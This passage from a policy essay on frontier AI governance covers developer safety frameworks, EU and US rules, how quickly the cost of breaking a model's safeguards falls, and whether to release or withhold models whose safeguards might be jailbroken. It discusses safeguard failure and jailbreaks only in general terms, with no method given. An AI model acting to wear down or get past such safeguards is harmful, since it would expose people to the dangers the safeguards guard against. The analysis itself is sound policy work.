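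Anthropic's main commitments are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The company brought in new versions on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new evidence, but it also means outsiders can't rely on a promise lasting as long as the model it covers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A minimum cost to break the safeguards would be one example of a numerical threshold.

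Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. METR (2025) based its example framework mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. The framework includes independent outside assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a review of the company's framework at least once a year or after important changes. METR doesn't believe that following its example would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

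A yearly review may be enough for a company's procedures but would be too slow for measuring a safeguard's strength. If *T* is eight months, the cost of breaking a frozen safeguard would fall 2.8-fold in a year at the human pace of research, and 23-fold if agents tripled that pace.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the European rules and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. In the meantime, it supports Californian bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors and safeguards against biological threats.

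A US proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and specify the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. If attack research speeds up as much as some of the illustrative cases assume, a fixed list of safeguards could be out of date soon after publication. A rule that sets a minimum cost to break the safeguards, with an expiry date, would stay useful for longer.

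### Buying time or holding back

Some people see safeguards mainly as a way to gain time. Toner, like Bernardi and colleagues, urges society to prepare for the spread of any dangerous ability, since other developers will eventually reproduce it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about hacking. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to repair weaknesses before attackers everywhere can use it to exploit them.

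On this view, a safeguard that lasts six months can be a success if hospitals and power companies use those months well. A release plan would then give defenders access first and set targets for what they should repair before the public release. However, the safeguard could create a sense of security that leads everyone to waste the time. A company can also promise that others will prepare when it has no way to make them.

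Others would withhold a model if its safeguards might fail, a position that is stronger than it looks when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a six-month release would bring $2 billion in benefits but cause $10 billion in extra harm if somebody broke the safeguard during that time. The release is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a break is below 20%. At a constant break rate, the safeguard would need a half-life of at least 19 months. If the harm were $100 billion, the chance would have to be below 2%, which would require a half-life of about 17 years, longer than any developer could demonstrate with today's tests.

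These invented figures leave out the harm that defenders prevent with the model's help, and both the harms and the benefits are hard to price. The figures also count only the harm that attackers couldn't have caused with another model. Holding a model back prevents little harm if an equally capable open model is about to appear, so the case for holding back is strongest for abilities that no other developer is close to matching. A restricted release like that of Mythos 5 can then provide some of the benefits while giving fewer people the chance to attack the safeguards.

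Governments also have to decide when to overrule a developer. In October 2026, Anthropic was lobbying for a law that would let the US government block a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or if the model might cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). The jailbreak in the Amazon report would almost certainly not have met that standard. Such a strict standard protects companies from another order like the one in June, but a forecast is most useful months before harm is imminent. A law limited to emergencies would give officials no way to act on a warning that an intact safeguard will probably become easy to break before the developer can replace it.
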